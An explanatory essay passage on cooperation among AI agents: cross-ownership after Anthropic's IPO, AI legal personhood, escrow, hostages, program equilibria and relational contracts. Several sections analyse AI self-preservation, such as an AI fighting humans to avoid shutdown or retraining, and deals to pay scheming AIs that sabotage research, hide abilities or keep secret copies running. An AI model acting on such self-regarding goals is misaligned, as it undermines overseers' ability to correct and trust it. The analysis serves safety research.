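The companies that develop AI, rent out computers and make chips also own parts of each other. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. After the sale, Amazon owns 14.7% of it and Google 13.7%. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these stakes are worth over $300 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, and that both companies also sell AI that competes with Anthropic's. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners agreed to buy a combined $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a separate sale, with Google and Nvidia committing $10 billion each.

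Amazon lent Anthropic money in exchange for notes that it can convert into shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. Amazon keeps the notes, so it can still profit from them if Anthropic's value rises.

These stakes separate profit from control almost completely. Amazon and Google hold shares that generally carry no votes, while a company belonging to Anthropic's founders was expected to hold 50.1% of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Google's γ in Anthropic is therefore close to zero in the general formula, and Anthropic has no financial reason to spare Google's profits unless its founders have large holdings in Google. Google does have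 a reason to spare Anthropic's profits, because if it takes a customer from Anthropic and gains $100 of profit that Anthropic would have made, its share of Anthropic's profit falls by $13.70.

The two-firm market shows roughly what such a one-sided stake does. If one firm gives the other's profit a weight of 0.137 and gets none in return, it cuts its output from 4 to 3.62. The other firm expands from 4 to 4.19, filling part of the gap, and the price rises by about 5%. The firm with the stake then earns 17.6, including its share of the other's profit, compared with 18.2 if both had kept producing 4. A one-sided stake can therefore leave its holder worse off, because the other firm expands when the holder cuts back. The AI market isn't much like this model, since its products differ and its firms are racing to improve them, so the 5% isn't a forecast.

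Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's suppliers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036. Online marketplaces run by cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A customer that depends so much on a supplier is open to hold-up. Amazon's stake reduces this danger a little. If Amazon charges Anthropic an extra dollar for computing, it loses 14.7 cents of that dollar through its share of Anthropic's profits but keeps the other 85.3 cents, so Anthropic still needs its contracts.

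### Interests that shares can't align

A merger combines everything two agents want, while a share in a rival pays only money. Suppose that when A defects, it also gains control of a machine it runs on, which is worth 0.8 points to A and which it can't divide or sell. Even if A and B have swapped half of their points, A gets 2.5 + 0.8 = 3.3 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating, so it defects. A merged agent with equal weights would count the machine too, but it would still cooperate, because the total is 5.8 if A defects and 6 if both cooperate.

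This limit is serious for agents with self-regarding goals. An AI that wants to go on existing, or to keep its present goals, can't give B a half share of its survival. The more an agent cares about things outside the shared account, the larger the stake it needs, and for some agents no stake is large enough. Shares also pay nothing if the other side can take all the profits, as a much stronger partner might.

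An agent can also sell its shares. Suppose A and B have swapped 40% of their points, and an outsider who expects them to cooperate pays A 1.2 points for its claim on B. A then defects while B cooperates. A keeps 3 of the 5 points it wins and has 4.2 with the payment, compared with 3 if it had cooperated. B gets 2, and the outsider gets nothing for its 1.2 points. This works only if the outsider doesn't foresee the defection, because otherwise it would pay nothing and A would have no reason to sell. A could achieve the same effect by keeping its shares and secretly betting against B's profits.

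Real stakes have the same weakness. According to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), Amazon and Google may sell their shares in Anthropic, and shares sold to an unrelated buyer become ordinary voting stock. A sale would end the seller's interest in Anthropic's success and give the buyer more influence over the company than the seller had.

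A and B could promise not to sell their shares or bet against each other, or they could keep the shares in an account that neither can touch until the game is over. But then the swap still depends on a contract, and somebody has to be able to see A's trades and enforce its promise.

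## Could AI agents own property and be held to their contracts?

People and companies usually rely on courts to enforce their promises. An AI agent can't go to court in its own name, so AIs that want to cooperate through contracts and ownership have to act through people who can, or enforce their agreements some other way.

### The law in 2026

A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Under current US law, humans and corporations are legal persons but AI systems are not, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). If a shop's AI agent orders $500 worth of paper, the shop owns the paper and owes the $500. If the agent harms someone, the victim has to sue the shop or the agent's developer. A California law signed in 2025 stops developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, according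 to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025).

The agent can still make a contract that binds the shop. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes. Under the act, two programs can form a contract even if no human has read the terms. According to *Delegating to Machines*, a set of conference slides, this requires that both parties have agreed in advance to deal electronically and that people get a chance to undo their mistakes. It is less clear whether a customer accepts a seller's terms when setting up the agent or when the agent later clicks, a question raised in FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent*.

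These rules give the owner a reason to keep the contract, but they may not give the agent one. If an agent that cares only about its own resources breaks a contract and a court orders the shop to pay $1,000, the agent loses nothing unless the shop then takes something from it.

Some legislators want to prevent AIs from ever becoming legal persons. Legislators in 12 states have proposed such bills since 2022, according to AI Frontiers, and four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed another by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). These laws have little immediate effect, because AIs already lack legal personhood, but they stop judges from recognising it later.

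Tennessee's bill excluded AI from the definition of a "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Corporations aren't natural persons either, but they can own property, so that wording alone might allow an AI to have the status of a corporation. However, AI Frontiers counts Tennessee among the states that ban AI personhood entirely.

An AI might also run a corporation that already has these rights. *How to Count AIs* proposes AI-controlled companies that would own the computers and sign the contracts. According to AI Frontiers, the enacted bans don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would close part of this gap by barring AIs from holding corporate office.

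### The case for giving AIs private rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that capable AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They defend these rights as a way to protect humans, whether or not AIs are conscious.

The argument begins with a conflict between humanity and an AI whose goals differ from ours. Suppose a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals, and the company would like to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI wants to prevent this, because it can't pursue its goals after being shut down or retrained. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs are those of the game between A and B multiplied by 1,000. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by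 attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, since it already expects humans to shut it down if they can. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. Suppose the right requires humans to keep the AI running while they make it work for them, and this moves 1,500 of their 5,000 payoff to the AI. The AI would then rather obey (1,500) than fight (1,000), and humans would rather exploit it (3,500) than leave it alone (3,000).

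If a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no transfer would achieve this. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 2,999. Humans would do better by leaving the AI alone, in which case the AI would do best by attacking.

A peace contract wouldn't help either, because whoever broke it could destroy the courts along with the other side. Salib and Goldstein propose many small contracts instead. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and an ordinary court could enforce the deal. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

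This result depends on both sides caring a great deal about the distant future. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just require more trades. But with a discount factor of δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, all future trade would be worth 3,000, and adding more trades could not raise the total to 5,000.

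Mutual attack also remains stable. An agent that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade. If all future trade is worth 5,001, a 0.1% chance that the other side will attack is enough to make attacking the better choice. If trade is worth 10,000, an agent should trade unless it thinks an attack is more than 83% likely. So contract rights can make peace possible, but each side still needs some reason to expect it.

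Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is better evidence of cause and effect, but neither study involved a party that could replace its trading partners with copies of itself.

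### Would AIs still need to trade with people?

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails once humans have nothing to offer. They think human labour may stay useful for a long time because of comparative advantage, which lets even a party that is worse at everything gain from trade.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or repair 20 pumps, while a human can write one report or repair one pump. The AI could write five reports in the time it takes to repair one pump. If it gives the human three reports in exchange for repairing a pump, it ends up with two more reports than if it had done the repair itself. The human gets three reports for an hour's work, instead of the one they could have written.

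However, this shows only that trading is better than not trading. Suppose the AI could write 50 more reports an hour by taking the land and energy that support the human, but gains only two by trading. It would then respect the human's property only if something else made theft worse for it than trading.

AI Frontiers lists other dangers. An AI could use property rights to gain wealth and political power at everyone else's expense. If AIs could also vote, a company could create a huge number of voters by copying one. Legal status might let developers avoid responsibility for harm. If an AI that owned $50,000 caused $10 million of damage, its victims would want to sue the company that made it. An expert interviewed in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* said the parent company's liability would depend partly on whether it had followed corporate formalities and whether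 it could have foreseen the AI's actions.

Legislators could grant some of these rights without others, since an AI doesn't need the right to vote to sign a contract. AI Frontiers favours keeping such options open, although it doubts that today's language models should become legal persons. It also suggests that courts could penalise an AI directly by ordering that its access to computing power be cut off.

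### Deals with AIs that may be plotting

Humans could try to make deals with AIs before the law changes. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Developers could pay such an AI to reveal its real goals, stop sabotaging research and point out security holes.

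Suppose an AI values seizing power at 100 and has a 1% chance of succeeding, so the expected value of trying is 1. If it thinks humans are 50% likely to keep their word, accepting any offer worth more than 2 is better than trying. An AI with a 40% chance of success would want more than 80, so humans have to make the deal early, while the AI's chance of success is still low.

Self-regarding goals make these deals more attractive. An AI that wants the world to contain paperclips might help its successor take over, hoping that the successor will also want paperclips. But an AI that wants resources for itself gains nothing from a successor that wants to keep them for itself. As Redwood Research points out, the first AI would need to build a successor that is loyal to it, or trade with someone.

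Because the AI can't sign a contract, Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent it. The developer would donate money to the foundation for the AI's benefit, and most of it would stay in escrow, held by a third party until agreed conditions were met. Years later, people with better tools for reading an AI's motives could check whether it had kept its side of the deal. The AI would have to trust the foundation more than the developer, though Redwood Research admits that binding the trustees legally might be hard.

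The AI has good reasons to be suspicious. Developers can erase its memory of the negotiation but keep whatever it revealed. They also sometimes train AIs on invented facts, so the foundation might be a trick. Redwood Research thinks developers could become more credible by paying promptly for smaller favours and by spending money on the foundation in advance.

The AI's promises are also hard to check. One reader of Redwood Research's proposal worried that an AI would exaggerate how dangerous its successor was to get a better price. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favors deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, such as paying for proof that the AI had been hiding its abilities.

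The same essay argues that good deals may not always exist, even if both sides trust each other. A developer can't promise a share of the future on behalf of all humanity. If AI improves very quickly, there may be little time between an AI too weak to need paying and one too strong to accept a deal. And if an AI wants something the developer can easily provide, withholding it as a bargaining chip may be wrong, but giving it away would leave the developer with less to trade.

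### Deposits and hostages

Two AIs can make some agreements enforceable by handing over something valuable in advance. Suppose A and B each place 2.5 points in escrow before they play, and an agent that defects loses its deposit to the other. The payoffs are the same as with a court that imposes a fine of 2.5, so both cooperate.

A deposit is easier to collect than a fine because the escrow holder already has the money. A court can't collect from an agent that has spent everything or that its operator has deleted. But someone still has to find out who defected, and if the escrow holder misses some defections, the deposits must be larger, just as a court's fines must be. An agent with only 1 point to deposit can't take part. The escrow holder could also steal the deposits, so it needs a reputation or a deposit of its own at stake.

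The economist Oliver Williamson compared such pledges to the hostages rulers once exchanged to secure treaties. A good hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. If A gives B something worth 3 to A and nothing to B, A loses more by defecting than it gains, and B has no reason to keep the hostage if A cooperates. If the hostage were also worth 3 to B, B would be tempted to keep it whatever A did.

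Hostages are useful for agents that care about things they can't share. If A is an AI, it can't share its survival with B as it could share its profits, but it can give B the only key to its encrypted backup. The backup may be very valuable to A even if it is worthless to B.

Even a hostage that is worthless to B gives B power over A. If the backup is worth 3 points to A, B can demand almost 3 points for the key. A can protect itself by holding a hostage from B, so that each has something to lose if the other retaliates. Another weakness of software hostages is that they are easy to copy. If A secretly keeps a second backup, the first is worth nothing to A, and B has no good way to rule this out.

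### Smart contracts and the advantage of going first

A smart contract is a program that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules. It usually runs on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can change it. A and B could send their deposits to a smart contract instead of an escrow holder. The program accepts a deposit from anyone with the right digital key, whether human or AI.

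A smart contract can take only the money already in it. It also can't detect events outside the blockchain, so if A was supposed to deliver a machine, someone has to report whether it arrived, and B might bribe that person. The contract will also execute a badly written rule exactly, even if both parties would now prefer something else.

Reliable commitments can also help an agent make threats. Suppose A can bind itself before B acts, and publishes a program that will cooperate if B cooperates and gives A 1.9 points in advance, and will defect otherwise. If B accepts, it gets 3 − 1.9 = 1.1. If it refuses, A defects and B gets at most 1. B therefore accepts, and A gets 4.9 of the 6 points.

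B would have done better by committing first. It could have published a program that never pays and cooperates only if A does. A would then cooperate, and each would get 3. B could also have made A's demand first and received 4.9. If both commit to that demand at the same moment, neither gets paid and both defect. Agents that can bind themselves easily may therefore waste effort racing to commit first, or get stuck with incompatible threats. The driver who promised to pay 20 points for a choice it never meant to make used commitment in a similar way.

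### Programs that read each other

Neither agent has to go first if both commit at the same time and each commitment can depend on the other. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

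In the game between A and B, both could submit this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. If A submits any other program, B's program defects, and A gets at most 1. Neither has a reason to change its program. They cooperate in a single game, with no fines, deposits or plans to meet again, although each still cares only about itself.

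Program equilibria can also divide the gains unequally. Suppose both programs contain the rule "B cooperates, and A tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate, as long as the texts match." A then gets an average of 4 points and B gets 1.5. This is also an equilibrium, because if B submitted a different program, A's program would defect and B would get at most 1 point. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The agents still have to bargain over which program to submit.

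Comparing texts is fragile, because if A's programmer adds even a blank line, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Checking what the other program does would be better. A program could simulate the other and copy its move. But if both programs do this, A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and neither ever reaches a decision.

The researcher Caspar Oesterheld found a simple solution. Each program cooperates automatically 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. After about 20 steps on average, one of the simulated programs cooperates automatically. The program simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Two such programs always cooperate, even if different programmers wrote them in different ways. A program that always defects gets 5 points 5% of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.2, so cooperating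 is still better.

These programs respond to each other before either has moved, so they don't need to detect a breach afterwards, as a court does. But like the contract that fined only defection, they bind the agents only within the game the programs play. If A controls a second machine that can steal B's points once the game is over, A's program doesn't constrain what that machine does.

### Building an agent together

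Program equilibrium also requires each agent to run the program it shows the other. Otherwise, A could show B the cooperative program and run one that always defects. B's program would cooperate, and A would get 5.

Tim Freeman suggested a way to prevent this, which Dai called secure joint construction. Suppose A wants to prove to B that it will follow a program S. A and B watch together as a new machine is built and check that it runs S. Then A hands over all its resources to the new machine and shuts down. B no longer needs to know what program A was running, because A has nothing left to act with.

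If S maximises a weighted sum of A's and B's utilities, and B hands over its resources too, this is the merger that Dai described. But A and B could instead build a much more limited agent that makes both moves in the running game, cooperates for each of them, gives each 3 points and then shuts down. They would hand it control of this one game and keep everything else.

Such an agent lies between a contract and a merger. It controls the resources involved, as a merged agent would, so neither A nor B can break the agreement. But it follows agreed terms and leaves both founders in existence with their own goals, as a contract does. This avoids the problem a self-regarding agent faces in a full merger, since A still exists to receive its 3 points.

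The founders must decide how much freedom to give the agent. Suppose it finds the stalling move that gives A 4 points and B nothing. If its program covers only cooperation and defection, it may not know whether to use the move. If A and B tell it to do whatever gives them the highest total, it will ignore the move, but they will have given it a combined utility function. The more situations they want it to handle and the more resources they give it, the closer they come to merging.

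A jointly built agent could also check an AI's claim without revealing the secret behind it. Suppose A claims it would win a war with a weapon that would become useless if revealed. A and B could build a judge that examines the weapon, awards A a larger share if the claim is true, and reveals nothing else. This resembles Hanson's safe, but the judge also controls the resources, so B can't ignore its decision. One objection raised in an online debate about the idea is that B learns something useful as soon as A mentions a secret weapon.

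### Can agents check what they are building?

With joint construction, B must be able to trust the factory instead of A's program. B has to check that the chips contain no hidden controls and that the tools don't alter the program during installation. B also has to check that A has handed over everything it promised. An AI might shut down one copy of itself in front of B while another copy keeps running elsewhere with a hidden store of money. This matters less for an agent that handles a single game, because A and B only need to hand over what is at stake in that game.

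The two agents could run their programs on a machine they both already trust, rather than build anything themselves. A blockchain serves as that machine for smart contracts, since anyone can read the program and many computers check that it ran correctly. Some computer chips can also produce a signed statement of which program they have loaded, though the agents then have to trust the chip's maker.

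Even the right program may be impossible to understand. B could receive all the weights of A's neural network and still not know whether A would keep its word. For this reason, Ngo thought joint construction was less useful for networks that nobody can interpret.

Two copies of the same network can at least confirm that they are identical without understanding how the network works. But identical code helps only if it makes each copy cooperate with the other. The two robots that fought over a barrel of oil ran the same program. Copies can also behave differently if they receive different instructions, so B would have to check A's instructions as well as its network.

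For a small agreement, A and B can each write a short, readable program, hand it the points at stake and let it play. They don't need to understand each other's minds, because even a network that nobody can interpret can write a ten-line program that anyone can check. But A could still use the resources it hadn't handed over however it liked, including to attack the machine that runs the program.

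## What keeps an agreement alive when nobody can enforce it?

Two agents who expect to deal with each other again can keep a promise that no court, deposit or readable program enforces. Economists call such a promise a relational contract, and it lasts only while each side values the future relationship more than what it could gain from a breach. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, an overview of the theory, says in a footnote that all enforcement is, at some level, self-enforcement. This includes enforcement by courts, because no higher power forces judges and police officers to do their jobs.

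### Today's gain against tomorrow's loss

Suppose A and B play their game repeatedly. The discount factor, δ, is how much a point in the next round is worth now. If A doesn't mind waiting for its points but each round has a 10% chance of being the last, δ is 0.9. Both agents cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever.

An agent that defects gets 5 instead of 3 today, a gain of 2. From the next round on, it gets 1 instead of 3, so it loses 2 in every later round. An endless series of such losses is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. The agents therefore keep the agreement if

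5 − 3 ≤ (3 − 1) × δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The punishment needs no enforcer either, since an agent that expects the other to defect does best by defecting too.

The more an agent can gain by defecting, the more it must value future rounds for cooperation to last. Suppose a lone defector can also seize 16 points that the other agent has saved, which raises its payoff from 5 to 21. Then δ must be at least (21 − 3)/(21 − 1) = 0.9. If an agent's operator is more than 10% likely to replace it each round, nobody can trust that agent in this game, however patient it is. If the relationship ends when either agent disappears, even a 6% risk for each is too high, because both survive a round only 88% of the time.

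Cooperation also breaks down if both agents know which round is the last. In round 10 of 10, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. They can foresee this in round 9, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

People often cooperate in such games anyway. David Kreps and colleagues suggested in 1982 that this happens because some players may be sincere reciprocators, who always copy the other player's last move. Suppose A is in round 9 and expects B to cooperate. Defecting now gains A 2 points, but if B is a sincere reciprocator, cooperating now lets A collect 5 points instead of 1 in the last round. A should wait until the last round to defect if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to be sincere. Earlier in the game, a smaller chance is enough.

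### Too many stable outcomes

Mutual cooperation is only one of many patterns that patient agents can keep up. The folk theorem is roughly that if δ is close enough to 1, agents can sustain any pattern that gives each agent more on average than that agent could secure alone.

In this game, each agent can secure 1 point a round by defecting. A might therefore insist on defecting in three rounds out of five while B always cooperates, which gives A an average of 4.2 points and B an average of 1.2. B accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1. A's average could be anything from 1 to just under 4.33, and permanent mutual defection is also stable.

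The theorem shows that selfish agents can cooperate without a court, but not whether they will or who will get the gains. A merged agent that weighted everyone's goals equally would choose the highest total payoff, while separate agents first have to expect the same pattern of play. A recommendation can help them form that shared expectation. In an experiment by Jordi Brandts and Bentley MacLeod, people followed the stable pattern the researchers recommended, even when another stable pattern would have been better for everyone. They often departed from the recommendation in more complicated games with several steps.

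### Paying for work that no court can judge

Agents that can pay each other have more ways to keep an agreement going. MacLeod and Malcomson (2023), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, revisit their 1989 theorem about a buyer who can see how well a supplier works but can't prove it in court.

Suppose careful work costs the supplier 4 a month and is worth 10 to the buyer, while careless work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The supplier and the buyer could each earn 1 a month elsewhere. Careful work creates 6 a month, which is 4 more than the combined 2 they would earn apart.

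The buyer could pay 1 in advance and promise a bonus of 4 for careful work. The supplier then earns 1 after its costs, the same as elsewhere, and the buyer earns 5. The buyer can save 4 today by withholding the bonus but would lose 4 in every later month, so it pays the bonus if δ is at least 0.5. The buyer could instead pay 9 in advance, in which case the supplier earns 5 and the buyer earns 1. The supplier can save 4 today by working carelessly but would lose 4 in every later month, so it works carefully if δ is at least 0.5.

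MacLeod and Malcomson proved that the two sides can sustain careful work exactly when their joint future gain, discounted to today, is at least the cost of the work. This threshold is the same however they divide the gain, because only the total matters.

An agreement that nobody can enforce can last only if at least one side is better off in it than it would be elsewhere. Otherwise, neither side loses anything by breaking it. Suppose a thousand AI agents compete for ten customers. A customer who breaks a promise can replace the agent immediately, so losing an agent doesn't hurt the customer. MacLeod and Malcomson found that the market makes as many matches as possible only if the extra gain goes to the more plentiful side, here the agents. A customer should then turn down an agent that offers to work for the minimum, because that agent would lose nothing by being caught slacking. This is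 a problem for Hanson's economy, where competition pushes wages close to the cost of staying alive.

Relational contracts can be simple even when luck affects the results. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) showed that the best agreement can often use the same terms in every period. If the buyer can't see the supplier's effort, the agreement needs only two levels of pay, one for good results and one for bad. The value of the future relationship limits how large a bonus the buyer can credibly promise, so the buyer does best by paying the largest credible bonus whenever the result suggests real effort. If only the supplier knows its costs in each period, the best agreement may call for the same inefficient level of effort whatever those costs are.

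Ownership changes how tempting a breach is. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) describes an upstream party that uses a machine to make a good for a downstream party, where either party can own the machine.

For example, suppose a part is worth 30 to the buyer if the supplier takes care and 20 otherwise. The buyer has promised 22 for a good part and 14 for an ordinary one. If the buyer owns the machine, it owns the parts, so it can pay 14 as a fixed wage and then refuse the extra 8 for good work. The future relationship has to be worth at least 8 to prevent this.

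If the supplier owns the machine, the buyer has to buy the part even after breaking its promise. Suppose another customer would pay 10 for either kind of part, and the buyer and supplier split the difference when they bargain. The price is then 20 for a good part and 15 for an ordinary one. The buyer saves only 2 by refusing to pay 22, and the supplier gains only 1 by refusing to sell an ordinary part for 14. A relationship worth 3 is enough to prevent both.

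But if the outside price swings between 2 and 18, the bargained price can fall to 16 for a good part and rise to 19 for an ordinary one. The buyer can then save 6 and the supplier gain 5, so the relationship has to be worth 11. The supplier should therefore own the machine when outside prices are steady, and the buyer should own it when they vary a lot.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the "divisions" model, in which a firm runs its divisions like separate companies. Baker and colleagues proved that a firm can't exactly copy the incentives of a market. The owner could promise to pay a division what the market would have paid, then keep the money. Since the arrangement is worth no more than the market it copies, the owner loses nothing when the division stops trusting the promise. This problem doesn't apply to Dai's firm staffed by copies with one shared goal, because the copies don't need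 to be paid.

A better fallback can also undermine an informal agreement. If a weak court raised what A and B each get without trust from 1 point to 2, the agreement would hold only if δ were at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 0.67, instead of 0.5. At a δ of 0.6, the court would therefore end their cooperation, and each would get 2 points per round instead of 3. But formal and informal agreements can support each other. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation* describes a worker and a manager who contract over monitoring technology, which can make it easier to tell whether either has kept an unwritten promise.

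### Mistakes and apologies

Permanent punishment hurts both agents when mistakes happen. Suppose A and B rely on a log that wrongly records a defection in 5% of the rounds in which both cooperate. They then cooperate for only 20 rounds on average before they permanently stop cooperating. With a δ of 0.9, the relationship is worth about 2.4 points a round to each agent, compared with 3 if the log were perfect.

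They do better by defecting for only two rounds after each report and then cooperating again, which raises the value to about 2.8. But a shorter punishment is a weaker deterrent. Even with a perfect log, two rounds deter a defector only if δ is at least 0.62.

Another problem with punishing a partner is that mutual defection hurts the punisher as much as the defector. Once A has defected, both A and B would rather forget the matter and cooperate. If A expects this, B's threat of punishment doesn't deter it.

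The punishment is more believable if the victim benefits from it. After A defects, the agents could agree that A will cooperate in the next round while B defects, and that both will then return to cooperating. B gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. A gets 0 instead of 3, which deters it from defecting if δ is at least two thirds. A also accepts its punishment, because refusing would earn it only 1 instead of 0 in that round and would delay the return to cooperation.

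In 1989, Eric van Damme proposed punishments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the players wouldn't agree to renegotiate, and Levin extended the idea to relational contracts. It works well if the agents care only about expected money, because the defector can pay the victim. If one of them dislikes risk, both may prefer to renegotiate every possible punishment.

### When a whole community punishes

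An agent loses little by cheating a partner it rarely meets if only that partner will punish it. Suppose A deals with ten partners in turn, one per round, and δ is 0.9 per round. A won't see B again for ten rounds, and points that far away are worth only 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 of their value today. This is below 0.5, so A cheats B if only B will punish it. If all ten partners refuse to cooperate with anyone who has cheated one of them, A would be punished in the next round, so it stays honest.

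The news has to spread quickly, because A can cheat a new partner in each round until it does. If it takes k rounds to spread, A stays honest only if δᵏ is at least 0.5, by the same arithmetic as before. At a δ of 0.9, the news must spread within six rounds.

The economic historian Avner Greif made the best-known case that a real community worked like this. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, and many of their letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. They sent goods to agents overseas, who could easily have kept some of the proceeds. Greif argued that the merchants wrote to each other about their agents' conduct and that none of them would hire an agent who had cheated any of the others.

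Greif explained why even a selfish merchant would avoid hiring a known cheat. An agent with a clean record who steals loses all his future work for the community. A known cheat has already lost that work, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this reading of the letters. They found little evidence that the whole community had boycotted anyone, and argued that the traders also used courts, as European merchants did. Greif replied that they had misread the documents and that lawsuits mattered little in these relationships. The letters are hard to interpret because a community rarely has to carry out an effective threat, so a lack of recorded boycotts fits both accounts. The community could also have used gossip for small disputes and courts for large ones.

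Community punishment requires good records as well as news that spreads quickly. If B has defected before, A needs to know whether B cheated an honest partner or was punishing a cheater. As Tewolde and colleagues explain, records of what a partner's past partners did can reveal agents who free-ride by cooperating with everyone and leaving the punishment to others.

### What changes when the agents are software

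AI agents can deal with each other much more often than people can. Two firms that renew a contract once a year have a discount factor δ of about 0.95 from a 5% interest rate alone. Two programs that trade every minute lose almost nothing to interest between rounds, and their operators are unlikely to replace them in any given minute. For small, frequent deals, δ is therefore very close to 1.

This advantage has limits. Exchanging messages every second doesn't make a large deal that comes up twice a year any safer. Fast trading doesn't help either if warnings about cheaters spread slowly. If a warning takes a minute to arrive, an agent that makes a thousand deals a minute can cheat a thousand partners first. Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed in 1991 that shorter rounds can make cooperation harder if agents see only noisy evidence of each other's behaviour, because each round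 reveals less.

Cooperation also depends on how an operator replaces its agents. Replacing them on a random day only lowers δ, but if the operator announces the date in advance, A and B know which round is the last, and cooperation may unravel backward from that round. A successor could inherit the old agent's name and customers, but an agent that wants resources for itself gains nothing from a reputation that only its successor will use.

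Jacques Crémer showed in 1986 that agents with short lives can cooperate inside an organisation that outlasts them. Suppose a team has ten agents, each serves for ten days, and the operator replaces the oldest every day. An agent that does its share loses 4 points and gives every member, itself included, 1 point. An agent on its last day has no future points to lose, so it slacks, and the others accept this. An agent on its ninth day could gain 3 points by slacking as well. But if the team then stopped cooperating, that agent would lose the 9 points it could otherwise collect on its last day without working. Younger agents would lose even more. Nine of the ten agents therefore work each day.

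Operators can also erase an agent's memory, which protects anyone who has cheated it. If B has a 50% chance of forgetting a defection before it can respond, A expects only half the punishment, and δ must be at least 0.67 instead of 0.5. If the chance is 90%, δ must be at least 0.91. Agents could keep a shared record outside their own memories, but they would have to trust whoever maintains it.

The easiest way for a software agent to escape a bad record is to change its name. A person who cheats a neighbour can be recognised the next day, but a program can return under a new account, or have a copy cheat under another name while its own record stays clean. If everyone trusts newcomers, A can get 5 points a round by defecting and taking a new name each time.

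Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" (2001). If new names are free, a community has to treat newcomers badly, because it can't tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat. In the game, A must lose at least 2/δ points by taking a new name, or about 2.2 points at a δ of 0.9, to cancel the 2 points gained by defecting. The community could impose this loss by making newcomers cooperate for one round while their partners defect, which would lose them 3 points. Honest newcomers would lose these points too, which Friedman and Resnick considered unavoidable when names are free.

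Exchanging gifts at the start of a relationship can also discourage cheating. In a model by Carmichael and MacLeod, strangers can promise to cooperate, then cheat and leave for a new partner. The model assumes that a gift costs the giver more than it is worth to the receiver. If A and B each handed over 3 points in cash, the payments would cancel out and neither would lose anything by starting again elsewhere. If each instead spends 3 points on a gift worth 1 to the other, each loses 2 points with every new partner. With such gifts, cooperation is the only outcome that is stable under evolution.

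Friedman and Resnick also proposed that a trusted authority give each person one name that they can't replace, without revealing who is behind it. This is harder with AI agents because one operator can run a million of them. The authority would have to give names to something scarcer than programs, such as registered companies, or ask for a deposit with each name.

### How language models play repeated games

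Researchers have tested whether language models behave as the theory recommends. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against simple scripted players. When one scripted player defected in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again.

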